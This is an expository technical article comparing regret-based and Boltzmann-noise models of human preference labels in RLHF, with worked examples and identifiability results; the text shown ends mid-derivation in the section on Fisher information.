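# Regret-based and Boltzmann-noise models of human preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback

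## What a preference label is assumed to record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an agent when nobody can write down its goal as a formula. People compare pairs of behaviours and say which they prefer. A program uses their answers to estimate what they want, and the agent then trains to score well on that estimate. Researchers have used RLHF on simulated robots and video games, and developers of chat assistants use it to fine-tune language models.

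Someone who picks the left-hand clip may do so because more good things happened in it, because the agent in it made better decisions, or by mistake. So every method in the family relies on a *preference model*, a rule that gives the probability of each answer from an assumed description of what the person wants. If the rule is wrong, the program still returns an estimate, and the output doesn't show the error.

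### The task, the segment and the label

A task with many steps is usually described as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the environment then moves it to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. If only one next state is possible, the transition is deterministic. A reward function r assigns a number to each transition, and the return is the sum of these numbers from some point onwards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Some tasks have a discount factor γ, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. The formulas are simplest without discounting (γ = 1) and with terminal states, after which all reward is zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the regret-based preference model, uses these conventions for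 most of its length.

Write V*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return of an agent that takes action a in s and behaves optimally from then on. The difference between them is the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is the expected return that the action throws away.

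In RLHF the programmer does not have the reward function r. The working assumption is that the labeller has one in mind and uses it to judge *segments*, which are short stretches of states and actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers excluded the pair from the data. Each remaining judgement is a preference label, which consists of two segments, σ₁ and σ₂, and two numbers, μ₁ and μ₂. The numbers are 1 and 0 if the labeller preferred σ₁, 0 and 1 if the labeller preferred σ₂, and ½ each for a tie.

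To learn from the labels, a program proposes a reward function r̂, usually a neural network, and asks how probable the labels would be if r̂ were the labeller's own. It then adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all labelled pairs:

loss(r̂) = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂) ]

Here P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) is the probability, under r̂, that the labeller prefers σ₁. A label with probability 0.9 under r̂ adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so minimising the loss favours reward functions that make the observed labels likely. Computing the loss requires a formula for P. Knox and colleagues describe all the main algorithms they compare as minimising this same expression, with different ways of calculating P.

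### Two choices inside one formula

Specifying P requires two decisions. The first is which quantity the labeller uses to rank segments. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the *segment statistic*. The second is how reliably labels follow that statistic and, if they contain errors, what kind.

The regret model and the Boltzmann model describe different parts of how a preference label is produced, so they are not competing explanations of human labels. Regret is a segment statistic, and its usual competitor is partial return, the reward collected within the segment. Boltzmann noise is a pattern of errors, and the simplest alternative is no errors at all. The 2022 paper combines the two by defining its regret model as a Boltzmann distribution over negated regret. Three years later, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues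 more carefully call that formula "a version of" the regret model, and they compare three preference models that differ only in the statistic. One can test whether regret fits human labels better than partial return with the noise held fixed, or whether Boltzmann noise fits them better than some other noise with the statistic held fixed.

### Partial return and regret

Partial return is the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

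partial return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + r at the last transition

A labeller who ranks segments by partial return ignores the situations in which a segment starts and ends. Knox and colleagues show why this is odd with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a crash is already likely when the clip starts, but the driver escapes with a scrape. If we invent rewards of −5 for the scrape, −100 for the crash and zero for everything else, the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −5. Partial return therefore ranks the first clip higher, even though its car is about to crash.

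Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. For a single deterministic transition it is the best return in prospect before the action, minus what the action paid and the best return still in prospect after it:

V*(sₜ) − [ rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) ]

Add this up along a segment and every intermediate V* appears twice, once with a minus sign as the end of one transition and once with a plus sign as the start of the next. These cancel, which leaves

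regret(σ) = V*(start) − [ partial return(σ) + V*(end) ]

Regret combines partial return with the values of the segment's start and end states, which partial return leaves out. In the car example, the doomed segment starts at a value of 0, earns a partial return of 0 and ends at a value of −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The rescued car starts at −5, because a scrape is the best outcome still possible, loses 5 in the scrape and ends at 0, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Regret is always 0 for an optimal segment and positive for any other.

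That last property fails once transitions are random. Knox and colleagues use a lottery ticket as an example of a bad decision with a lucky result. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and pays 100 one time in a hundred. Buying it has an expected return of −1 and not buying has a return of 0, so V* is 0 and buying should have a regret of 1. Yet the deterministic formula gives a winning purchase a regret of 0 − 98 = −98, far better than the 0 it gives to not buying, and gives a losing purchase a regret of 2.

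The repair is to take the luck back out. The luck in a transition is the difference between what actually followed and what the action promised on average, or [ rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) ] − Q*(sₜ, aₜ). For the winner it is 98 − (−1) = 99, and for the loser −2 − (−1) = −1. Adding it to the deterministic regret gives −98 + 99 = 1 for the winner and 2 − 1 = 1 for the loser: the same mistake, whatever the draw. In symbols the term rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) cancels, and the general definition of regret is

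regret(σ) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ] = − Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

With deterministic transitions Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is just rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁), and the two formulas agree.

Some people may reward luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question, and they observe that the uncorrected formula seems to suit labellers who judge outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate statistic, the change in expected return, which is partial return plus V*(end) minus V*(start). This equals negated regret when transitions are deterministic but differs from it when they are random. The human labels in the 2022 paper came from a deterministic task, so they cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

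Regret and partial return themselves also give identical predictions when transitions are deterministic and both segments begin in the same state and run to a terminal state. V*(end) is then zero for each segment and V*(start) is the same for both, so the difference in regret is the difference in partial return with the sign reversed. A language model that answers a prompt in a single turn comes close to this case, because two responses to one prompt share a starting point and each finishes the episode. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision in this way, which in effect erases the differences between preference models. The choice of statistic matters more in robotics, games, and multi-turn conversations.

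Regret-based labels assume that the labeller can tell good decisions from bad ones, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will hold less well where the labeller lacks expertise. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, argue that a person who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate how far a segment falls short of it. They still reject partial return because, in a goal-reaching task, an evaluator would prefer an agent approaching the goal to one retreating from it, even if their average distance from the goal is the same. Their own statistic adds to the segment's rewards an estimate of how the agent shown would fare if it continued with its current policy, so the labeller only has to extrapolate from behaviour just seen. This seems to weaken the assumption, but the statistic changes whenever the agent's policy does. Which statistic people follow is an empirical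 question, and in the 2022 experiment regret predicted the labels better than partial return did.

The word "regret" has two other technical uses. In the theory of online learning, it means the total return that an algorithm loses while it learns, here called the *learner's regret*. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives bounds on it over a run of K episodes. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) train language models on a regret computed step by step, and they include a footnote in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* to distinguish the two meanings. In economics, regret theory describes people who choose under uncertainty while anticipating how sorry they would be to discover that another option had turned out better.

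### Boltzmann noise and its limit

Let f stand for whichever statistic one has chosen, with its sign arranged so that higher is better: partial return itself, or regret negated. A Boltzmann model makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its score. With two segments,

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(β f(σ₁)) / [ exp(β f(σ₁)) + exp(β f(σ₂)) ]

Divide the top and the bottom by exp(β f(σ₁)) and this becomes

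P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−β [ f(σ₁) − f(σ₂) ]) )

which is the logistic function of β times the gap. The absolute scores have dropped out. Only the difference matters, and large differences produce fewer errors than small ones.

The multiplier β is the rationality parameter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as running from completely random choice at zero to deterministic optimal choice at infinity. With a gap of 1, the better segment wins half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and about 99% of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the probability that the better segment wins goes to 1 for any nonzero gap, while a gap of exactly zero gives 0.5 at every β. Labels in this limit are called noiseless. Papers that follow the physics convention use temperature, which is 1/β, and reach the same limit by setting it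 to zero.

Many papers omit β because the scale of r̂ can absorb it. Doubling every reward also doubles partial returns, values and regrets, so a labeller with β = 2 has the same label probabilities as a labeller with β = 1 and twice the rewards. This equivalence does not hold in the noiseless limit, where the size of the gap between two segments does not affect the labels.

Boltzmann noise therefore carries information about the size of the gap between two segments' scores. If the labels for a pair favour σ₁ 73% of the time, the gap times β is 1; if they favour it 88% of the time, it is 2. The algorithm of Assmus and colleagues collects several judgements of each pair, takes the fraction that favour σ₁, and inverts the logistic function to recover the difference in scores. Noiseless judgements would break the calculation, since a fraction of 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite gap. Knox and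 colleagues call this reliance on errors an undesirable crutch, because researchers usually add noise to represent human mistakes, and real mistakes may not follow the logistic curve closely enough to reveal the size of the gap.

The curve is much older than RLHF. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. Roger Shepard in 1957 and Duncan Luce in 1959 extended the rule to choices among several options. Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. Christiano and colleagues credit all four, and compare the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts each one's chance of winning. In 2017 they replaced the score with a deep network's predicted reward, summed over a clip, and trained the network on the resulting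 loss at a scale nobody had tried. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula and stated explicitly that it amounts to assuming a stochastic teacher. Assmus and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most of the literature still assumes partial return with logistic noise.

Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that the labeller answers uniformly at random 10% of the time, because people make errors at some constant rate, even when the gap is extreme. Half of those random answers match what the labeller would have said anyway, so the change is equivalent to adding constant-flip noise that reverses each Boltzmann label with probability 5%. This caps the probability of any label at 0.95. Knox and colleagues note that the 2017 paper does not report how the 10% was chosen.

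No setting of β can represent a bias, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from optimal choice systematically, through framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudgement of small probabilities, and that noise around the optimum does not account for these departures. If preference labels disagree with partial return systematically, as they would if labellers cared where a segment ends, then partial return is the wrong statistic, and lowering β only hides the problem by treating the pattern as random error.

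### One pair of segments under four models

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) includes a small grid task in which partial return and regret differ. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each have the same partial return, −2, but their regrets are 4 and 0.

If both segments start six steps from the goal, V*(start) = −6. An agent that walks two steps towards the goal ends four steps away, and its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. An agent that walks two steps away from the goal ends eight steps away, and its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, which counts the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. The table gives the probability that a labeller prefers the segment with zero regret.

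| Segment statistic | Boltzmann noise (β = 1) | Noiseless |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return (−2 against −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regret (0 against 4) | 0.98 | 1 |

The 0.98 is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)). In this example, the probability changes little or not at all across a row, but rises from 0.5 to near certainty down a column. A labeller who ranks by partial return is indifferent between progress and retreat at any value of β, because the gap that β multiplies is zero.

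The example was chosen to favour the regret model, but part of what it illustrates is general. At any β above zero, Boltzmann noise leaves the better-scoring segment with more than half of the expected labels, so noise changes the size of the majority but not which segment receives it. Changing the statistic used to score the segments can reverse the majority. With the invented numbers for the two cars, a labeller who ranked by partial return with β = 1 would choose the car about to crash 99.3% of the time, and a noiseless one would choose it every time. A labeller who ranked by regret would choose the rescued car almost every time, with or without noise.

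All four combinations appear in the literature, sometimes more than one in the same paper. Boltzmann partial return is the default for fitting reward functions. Noiseless partial return is often used to produce labels when no human is available. In comparison experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller that always picked the clip with the higher true reward and reported indifference when the rewards were equal, which happened fairly often in Atari games where many clips score nothing. They still trained their learner using a preference model with Boltzmann noise plus 10% random answers. This is misspecification, meaning that the preference model used for learning differs from the process that produced the labels. In this case the model used the right statistic, partial return, and only the noise was wrong.

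*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses both a deterministic labeller, which compares segment returns, and a noisy labeller modelled on *B-Pref*. One of the noisy labeller's five disturbances gives later steps in a segment more weight than earlier ones. Strictly speaking, this changes the statistic being compared, although it is classed as noise. If an agent learns less well from such a labeller, that result alone doesn't show whether the changed statistic or the noise is responsible.

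Knox and colleagues fitted the Boltzmann regret model to human labels. Noiseless regret matters mainly for theory, and their theorem on what can be inferred from unlimited regret labels holds with or without noise.

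## Proofs about unlimited labels

A preference model is identifiable if unlimited labels for every pair of segments would determine which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable with or without noise, and that the partial return model can fail to be identifiable. One of these failures disappears if the labeller makes Boltzmann errors.

The definition of identifiability assumes an environment whose transition probabilities the learner knows. A labeller with reward function r and discount factor γ labels every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely often, and each label is a random draw from the preference model P. The learner then uses the same P to find all the reward functions and discount factors that minimise the cross-entropy loss. The model is identifiable if, for every environment, segment length and true reward, every minimiser has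 exactly the same optimal policies as r and γ.

The definition assumes that the learner and labeller share P, which rules out misspecification, and that the learner can find a reward function that minimises the loss. For the regret model, this requires computing optimal values for each candidate reward function. With unlimited labels for each pair, the fraction favouring σ₁ over σ₂ equals its probability under P, and a reward function minimises the loss only if it reproduces all these probabilities. A model therefore does not meet the definition when two reward functions with different optimal policies produce the same probability for every pair.

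Knox and colleagues describe this as a normative analysis. It concerns which labels would be most informative if people could be persuaded to give them, and does not address which labels people actually give.

### Why regret labels are sufficient

The regret theorem covers any model in which the segment with lower regret is preferred more than half the time and two segments with equal regret are each preferred exactly half the time. This includes Boltzmann regret, noiseless regret, and any constant-flip noise that reverses fewer than half the labels.

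A reward function r̂ that minimises the loss gives the same label probabilities as the true r. The same segment of each pair is therefore preferred more than half the time under both functions, so both give the same ranking of segments by regret. Regret is zero for optimal segments and positive for all others, so the segments tied for first place are exactly the optimal ones.

Every optimal action appears in at least one of these top segments, because an agent can take that action and then act optimally for the remaining n − 1 steps, and no suboptimal action appears in any of them. The top group therefore identifies the optimal actions in every state, and a policy is optimal if and only if it takes only those actions. Since r and r̂ have the same top group, they have the same optimal policies, which completes the proof.

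The argument uses only the top tier of the ranking. It doesn't depend on how often the better segment wins, so noise makes no difference once the majority preferences are known. The argument also relies on regret having the same minimum in every state. An agent in a bad state can still act optimally from there, and its segment then ties for first place with optimal segments from better states. A ranking by partial return lacks this property, because a segment near a large reward may beat every segment elsewhere even if the agent in it wastes time.

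### A safe action and a risky one

Knox and colleagues use a task with a single decision to show that noiseless partial return is not identifiable. The safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives either r_win or −10, each with probability one half. The episode then ends.

If r_win is 11, the risky action is worth (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5 on average and is optimal. If r_win is 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average and the safe action is optimal. A learner should be able to tell these two cases apart.

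Only three one-step segments are possible: the agent plays safe, gambles and wins, or gambles and loses. A noiseless labeller who ranks them by partial return puts the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last. The order is the same for any positive prize, including 9 and 11. A reward function with a prize of 9 therefore perfectly fits the labels of someone whose prize is 11, but it leads to the wrong action. Training with a different preference model wouldn't help, because the two prizes produce identical labels.

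Suppose the labeller instead has Boltzmann noise with β = 1. With a prize of 11, the probability of preferring the safe segment to the winning one is 1/(1 + e¹¹), about 1 in 60,000. With a prize of 9, it is 1/(1 + e⁹), about 1 in 8,100. Because these probabilities differ, unlimited labels would now separate the two cases. But the evidence would come from labels that look like mistakes, since nobody should prefer nothing to the prize. A thousand labels of this pair would probably contain no such mistake in either case.

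The gap between "safe" and "lose" is 10 for both prizes, so the labeller mistakenly prefers "lose" to "safe" about once in 22,000 labels. Gambling is the right decision exactly when the labeller prefers "safe" to "win" less often than that. The learner therefore has to infer the optimal action from the relative frequency of two very rare mistakes.

Regret labels reveal the same information directly. With a prize of 11, V* at the start is 0.5. The gamble has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. A Boltzmann labeller with β = 1 prefers a gambling segment to the safe one with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. With a prize of 9, the regrets swap and the probability is 0.38. The majority of a few dozen such labels will usually identify the better action, and a single label is enough if there is no noise.

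| Labeller | Label | Probability if prize is 11 | Probability if prize is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless partial return | safe over win | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann partial return | safe over win | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Boltzmann regret | gamble over safe | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Noiseless regret | gamble over safe | 1 | 0 |

Noise therefore helps here when labels depend on partial return, because it makes an otherwise impossible inference possible, though very slow. When labels depend on regret, noise hinders inference by raising the number of labels needed from one to dozens.

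This example needs the general version of regret, which removes the effect of luck from each transition. Knox and colleagues point out that the simpler deterministic formula shares partial return's weakness when outcomes are random. With a prize of 11, the simpler formula assigns regrets of −10.5 to the win, 0.5 to the safe choice and 10.5 to the loss. With a prize of 9, it assigns −9, 0 and 10. The order is again win, safe, lose in both cases, so a labeller who counts future prospects but still judges by actual outcomes would not provide the information the theorem needs.

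### Noise that carries information

In economics, an ordinal utility function only ranks outcomes, while a cardinal one also records how the gaps between them compare. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices between sure outcomes reveal only ordinal utility, but choices between lotteries can reveal cardinal utility. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on whether the possible gain outweighs the possible loss, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't settle that.

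In the gambling task, noiseless partial return labels are choices between sure outcomes. A regret label instead compares the gamble itself with the safe action, because the winning and losing segments get the same score, based on the gamble's expected return. The labeller has already weighed the gain against the loss, so a single noiseless label is enough to show the result.

Boltzmann noise supplies cardinal information in another way, because its error rate depends on the size of the gap and therefore reveals it. Constant-flip noise would not do this. If the labeller reversed 5% of labels at random, "safe over win" would appear 5% of the time with either prize, and the learner would learn no more than it would from noiseless labels.

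This method also needs β to be the same for every pair, or to vary in a known way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies labellers whose attention varies, so that each comparison has its own β and possibly a default leaning towards one option. A common β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. When β differs between pairs, label probabilities alone can't separate the size of a reward gap from the labeller's attention, however many labels there are.

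One example in the gambling task is a labeller whose prize is 9 and whose β is 11/9 when comparing win with safe, 21/19 when comparing win with lose, and 1 when comparing safe with lose. The products of β and the gap are 11, 21 and 10, the same as for a labeller with a prize of 11 and β = 1 throughout. The two labellers' labels match in every respect, but their optimal actions differ. The first labeller only has to be about 22% more attentive when comparing win with safe, and about 11% more attentive when comparing win with lose, than when comparing safe with lose.

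A learner can detect some patterns of attention from the labels. If one reward function explains all the labels, the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Many programs fit a reward without checking this. Xing gives an example with three items in which the labeller is ten times as attentive when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. The better item in every pair wins a majority of the labels, yet the fitted reward ranks B above A, the best item, because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does.

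The cardinal information in Boltzmann labels is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about errors. A pair that splits labellers 50–50 may be close in value, or it may contain a large difference that they find hard to see. The regret theorem is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies only on which segment the majority chooses. The proof still holds if uneven attention shrinks majorities without reversing them, but it fails if a default leaning is strong enough to reverse a majority.

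### Two failures that noise does not cure

Noiseless partial return can also fail in a deterministic environment, as Knox and colleagues show with a second counterexample. The reward values used here are invented. An agent at a junction can leave directly, for a reward of -10, or step into a side room. From the side room it can leave or step back to the junction. Every move except the direct exit has a reward of -4, so leaving through the side room totals -8 and is optimal. If those moves had a reward of -6 each, the detour would total -12 and the direct exit would be optimal.

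When segments are one step long, a noiseless partial return labeller ranks the direct exit below every other move and treats the other moves as equal, whether those moves all have reward −4 or all have reward −6. The labeller never compares the direct exit with two of the other moves taken together. Longer segments don't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed segment length, a long enough detour recreates it.

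With Boltzmann noise, the learner can infer that the direct exit is worse than the other moves by 6 in the first case and by 4 in the second. This distinguishes the two cases but doesn't determine which route is optimal. Subtracting 3 from the reward of every move in the first case gives the direct exit a reward of −13 and the other moves −7. The gap is still 6, and every label probability is unchanged. But the detour now has a total reward of −14, so the direct exit has become optimal.

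Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the number of steps to a segment's partial return. If both segments have the same number of steps, the addition cancels in the comparison, with or without noise and at any β. But it can change which policy is best if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. In a grid task where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best plan is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Partial return labels on equal-length segments fit both reward functions equally well.

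Regret changes with the shift because the optimal actions change. At the junction, with costs of 10 and 4, the direct exit has a regret of 2 and the step into the side room has a regret of 0, so a Boltzmann regret labeller with β = 1 prefers the side room with probability 0.88. After the shift, the direct exit has a regret of 0 and the side room has a regret of 1, so the probability drops to 0.27.

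A constant shift in reward does no harm if every episode lasts equally long or never ends. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, so often give tasks a fixed length. Another remedy is to include pairs in which one segment ends sooner than the other, since the constant then no longer cancels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 such pairs, with synthetic labels, to each of their datasets. This is sensible, but the information that determined whether an extra step is good or bad came from those synthetic labels, not from the people whose preferences the method was supposed to learn.

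The discount factor causes the other failure. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or take nothing now and 2 on the next step. If γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 1.8 and waiting is optimal, but if γ = 0.4, it is worth 0.8 and the agent should take the 1. The partial return of a one-step segment is its immediate reward, which doesn't depend on γ, so the labels are the same in both cases and the learner can't use them to tell which γ is correct. One-step regret does depend on γ, through the value of the next state, and in this example the majority label changes with the optimal action.

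Knox and colleagues consider this failure important because the best-known systems that fine-tune language models on human preferences use segments of length one. That seems to overstate the practical risk for single-turn responses, because when the response is the whole episode, nothing follows it for γ to discount. The problem arises when a developer collects labels on single steps and then trains an agent to plan over many steps.

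Supplying the discount factor γ along with the labels removes the ambiguity, but Knox and colleagues doubt that anyone knows it. A labeller's discounting can't be observed, and research in psychology and economics indicates that people don't usually discount by a constant factor per step. The regret theorem allows γ to be unknown but still assumes that a single γ exists, so it doesn't cover people who discount this way either.

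### How much of the reward the labels determine

Identifiability is a yes-or-no property. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask exactly which changes to a reward function leave the labels unchanged. They study labellers who rank by discounted return, which for a fragment of behaviour is partial return, and they take γ as given.

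Some of the changes they find are trivial. Rewards for transitions that can't occur never affect a label. Another, potential shaping, is less obvious. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for terminal states, and replace the reward r by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel along a trajectory, as the intermediate values do in deterministic regret, so the return of a complete trajectory changes only by −Φ(start). Andrew Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

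| Labels | Changes to the reward that leave the labels the same |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions only |
| Boltzmann, whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all start states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless, fragments of any length | At least multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
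| Noiseless, whole trajectories | At least the shaping above and multiplication by a positive number; the full set is unknown |
| Noiseless, lotteries over whole trajectories | The shaping above and multiplication by a positive number |

Rewards of impossible transitions are free in the third row as well, and those of unreachable transitions in the last two.

In the first row, Boltzmann labels determine the reward completely, constant included. This seems to contradict the constant-shift failure, but Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, including zero. Their proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the labeller prefers the transition with probability p, its reward is

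r = (1/β) log [ p / (1 − p) ]

When a clip is compared with a blank screen, adding a constant to every reward changes p because the constant doesn't cancel. Knox and colleagues require both clips to have the same length, and under that restriction it does cancel. Both results are correct, and together they suggest that the problem comes from how the comparisons are designed. It isn't clear how a person should choose between a clip and a blank screen, though people can at least say whether the clip was better than nothing.

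The third row shows that noiseless labels carry cardinal information in some environments. Skalse and colleagues construct one with a single state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a discounted return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once, so a labeller without noise reports a tie. Another reward function produces the same tie only if its two rewards have the same ratio. The preference order alone therefore determines the reward up to scale.

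In the gambling task, no segment collects more than one nonzero reward, so noiseless comparisons don't show how large the prize is relative to the loss. Any prize above zero and any loss below zero give the same order, but the optimal action depends on their sizes. This is why Skalse and colleagues exclude noiseless comparisons of segments from the data sources that are always sufficient for finding an optimal policy. They include Boltzmann comparisons of segments, but warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

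The result in the last row follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach. If the labeller compares distributions over trajectories, and so chooses between the safe action and the gamble itself, then noiseless labels are enough to determine the reward up to scale and harmless shaping.

### Optimal policies without the reward

The regret theorem guarantees the right optimal policies and nothing beyond that. What else regret labels contain depends on the noise after all.

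For one-step segments, the regret of taking action a in state s is −A*(s, a), so under Boltzmann noise the probability that (s, a) is preferred to (u, b) is the logistic function of β[A*(s, a) − A*(u, b)]. Inverting the logistic function and dividing by β gives the difference between the two optimal advantages. The definition of identifiability includes comparisons between different states, so the learner can compare every segment with a top-ranked one, whose optimal advantage is known to be zero, and the difference is then A*(s, a). Unlimited Boltzmann regret labels on single steps therefore determine the whole optimal advantage function if the learner knows β, and determine it up to scale if not.

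Noiseless labels on the same segments give only the order of the advantages. In the gambling task, a prize of 11 makes the safe action worse than the gamble by 0.5, and a prize of 20 makes it worse by 5. A noiseless regret labeller always prefers the gamble in both cases. A Boltzmann labeller with β = 1 prefers it 62% of the time in the first case and 99.3% in the second.

As long as the environment stays the same, the difference doesn't change what an optimal agent does. But suppose the developer collects labels in one environment and deploys the agent in another, where the gamble wins only 40% of the time. With a prize of 11, the gamble is now worth 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.6, and the agent should play safe. With a prize of 20, it is worth 2, and the agent should gamble. Noiseless regret labels from the first environment can't distinguish between the two prizes.

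Even an unlimited number of Boltzmann regret labels cannot distinguish some reward functions that call for different actions when the odds change. Suppose the original reward function pays 11 for winning a gamble and −10 for losing, while a rival pays 1 and 0. At even odds, the gamble is worth 0.5 under both, so the optimal advantages and the label probabilities are the same. At a 40% chance of winning, the gamble is worth −1.6 under the original, so the agent should play safe, but 0.4 under the rival, so the agent should gamble. Regret labels depend on an action's average payoff under the old odds, which doesn't show how the payoff was divided between outcomes.

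Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal advantage function determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average the same. Wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities, a suitable redistribution can give an action any expected reward. Regret labels of any length have the same problem, because regret is calculated from optimal advantages. The result requires that rewards can vary with the outcome as well as with the state and action, since otherwise there is nothing to redistribute.

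Boltzmann partial return does better here. From its labels, the learner can infer the gaps between win and safe (11) and between safe and lose (10), and then calculate the value of the gamble at any odds. Partial return therefore retains the information needed when the odds change, even though it makes the optimal action so hard to find in the original task. This advantage is theoretical as long as it depends on labels that occur once in 60,000 comparisons, and it disappears if the labels are noiseless.

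Even in a fixed environment, a learned reward function with the right optimal policies may not be enough, because practical training methods often stop at a policy that isn't optimal. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may then be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. The regret theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned reward function ranks suboptimal policies correctly.

### Watching someone who is still learning

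Knox and colleagues observe that an optimal demonstration, without any comparisons, shows that no other segment is better but not whether another is equally good. A regret label comparing two optimal segments is a tie, which shows that they are equally good.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a person who is still discovering what works, such as a viewer trying out film genres. A predictor sees the person's actions but not the rewards, and estimates the reward function after each step. One version of the problem assumes only that the person's regret (a different quantity from the regret of a segment) grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

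Low learner's regret reveals very little about the rewards. Someone who picks the same action at every step has zero learner's regret if that action pays 1 and all others pay 0, and also if every action pays the same. The person behaves identically in both cases, so in at least one of them the predictor's estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount at every step, and its total error grows in proportion to T. The predictor can still find a good action by copying the person's last action, but it can't determine how the alternatives compare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, copying loses at most 1 more in total than the bound on the person's own loss.

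The other version assumes that the person chooses with Boltzmann noise, based on reward estimates that converge to the truth. The person then keeps choosing bad actions, but chooses worse ones less often. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, the person ends up choosing the better one about 73% of the time, and the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 recovers the difference of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of a predictor that converts observed frequencies into rewards this way shrinks to zero, as long as no action's probability gets too close to zero. They fix the sum of the rewards in advance because frequencies determine only the differences between rewards. One of the conjectures they leave open concerns whether some algorithm can match the person's whole pattern of choices at a similar rate.

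The bound contains the inverse of the smallest action probability, so it becomes very loose when the person almost never chooses some action. Similarly, the labels in the gambling task become uninformative when a mistake happens once in 60,000 comparisons. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also doubt that the Boltzmann assumption describes people with limited abilities, because anyone whose errors followed the true rewards exactly would need to know them perfectly.

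## Proofs about limited labels

In the gambling task, a partial return labeller with Boltzmann noise eventually reveals the right action, but only through mistakes that occur once in thousands of comparisons. Identifiability results assume unlimited labels, so they don't account for how many are needed. Guarantees for finite data do, so they depend much more heavily on assumptions about errors.

Most of these guarantees treat a whole response as a single decision, so using regret instead of partial return doesn't change the labels. The theorems differ mainly in how they model noise.

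### How much one label reveals

Let g be the gap between two segments' scores and p the probability that a Boltzmann labeller prefers the first. Fisher information measures how sharply a label distinguishes the true g from nearby values. It is the average squared slope of the label's log-probability with respect to g. The slope is β(1 − p) for a label favouring the first segment and −βp for a label favouring the second, so the average is

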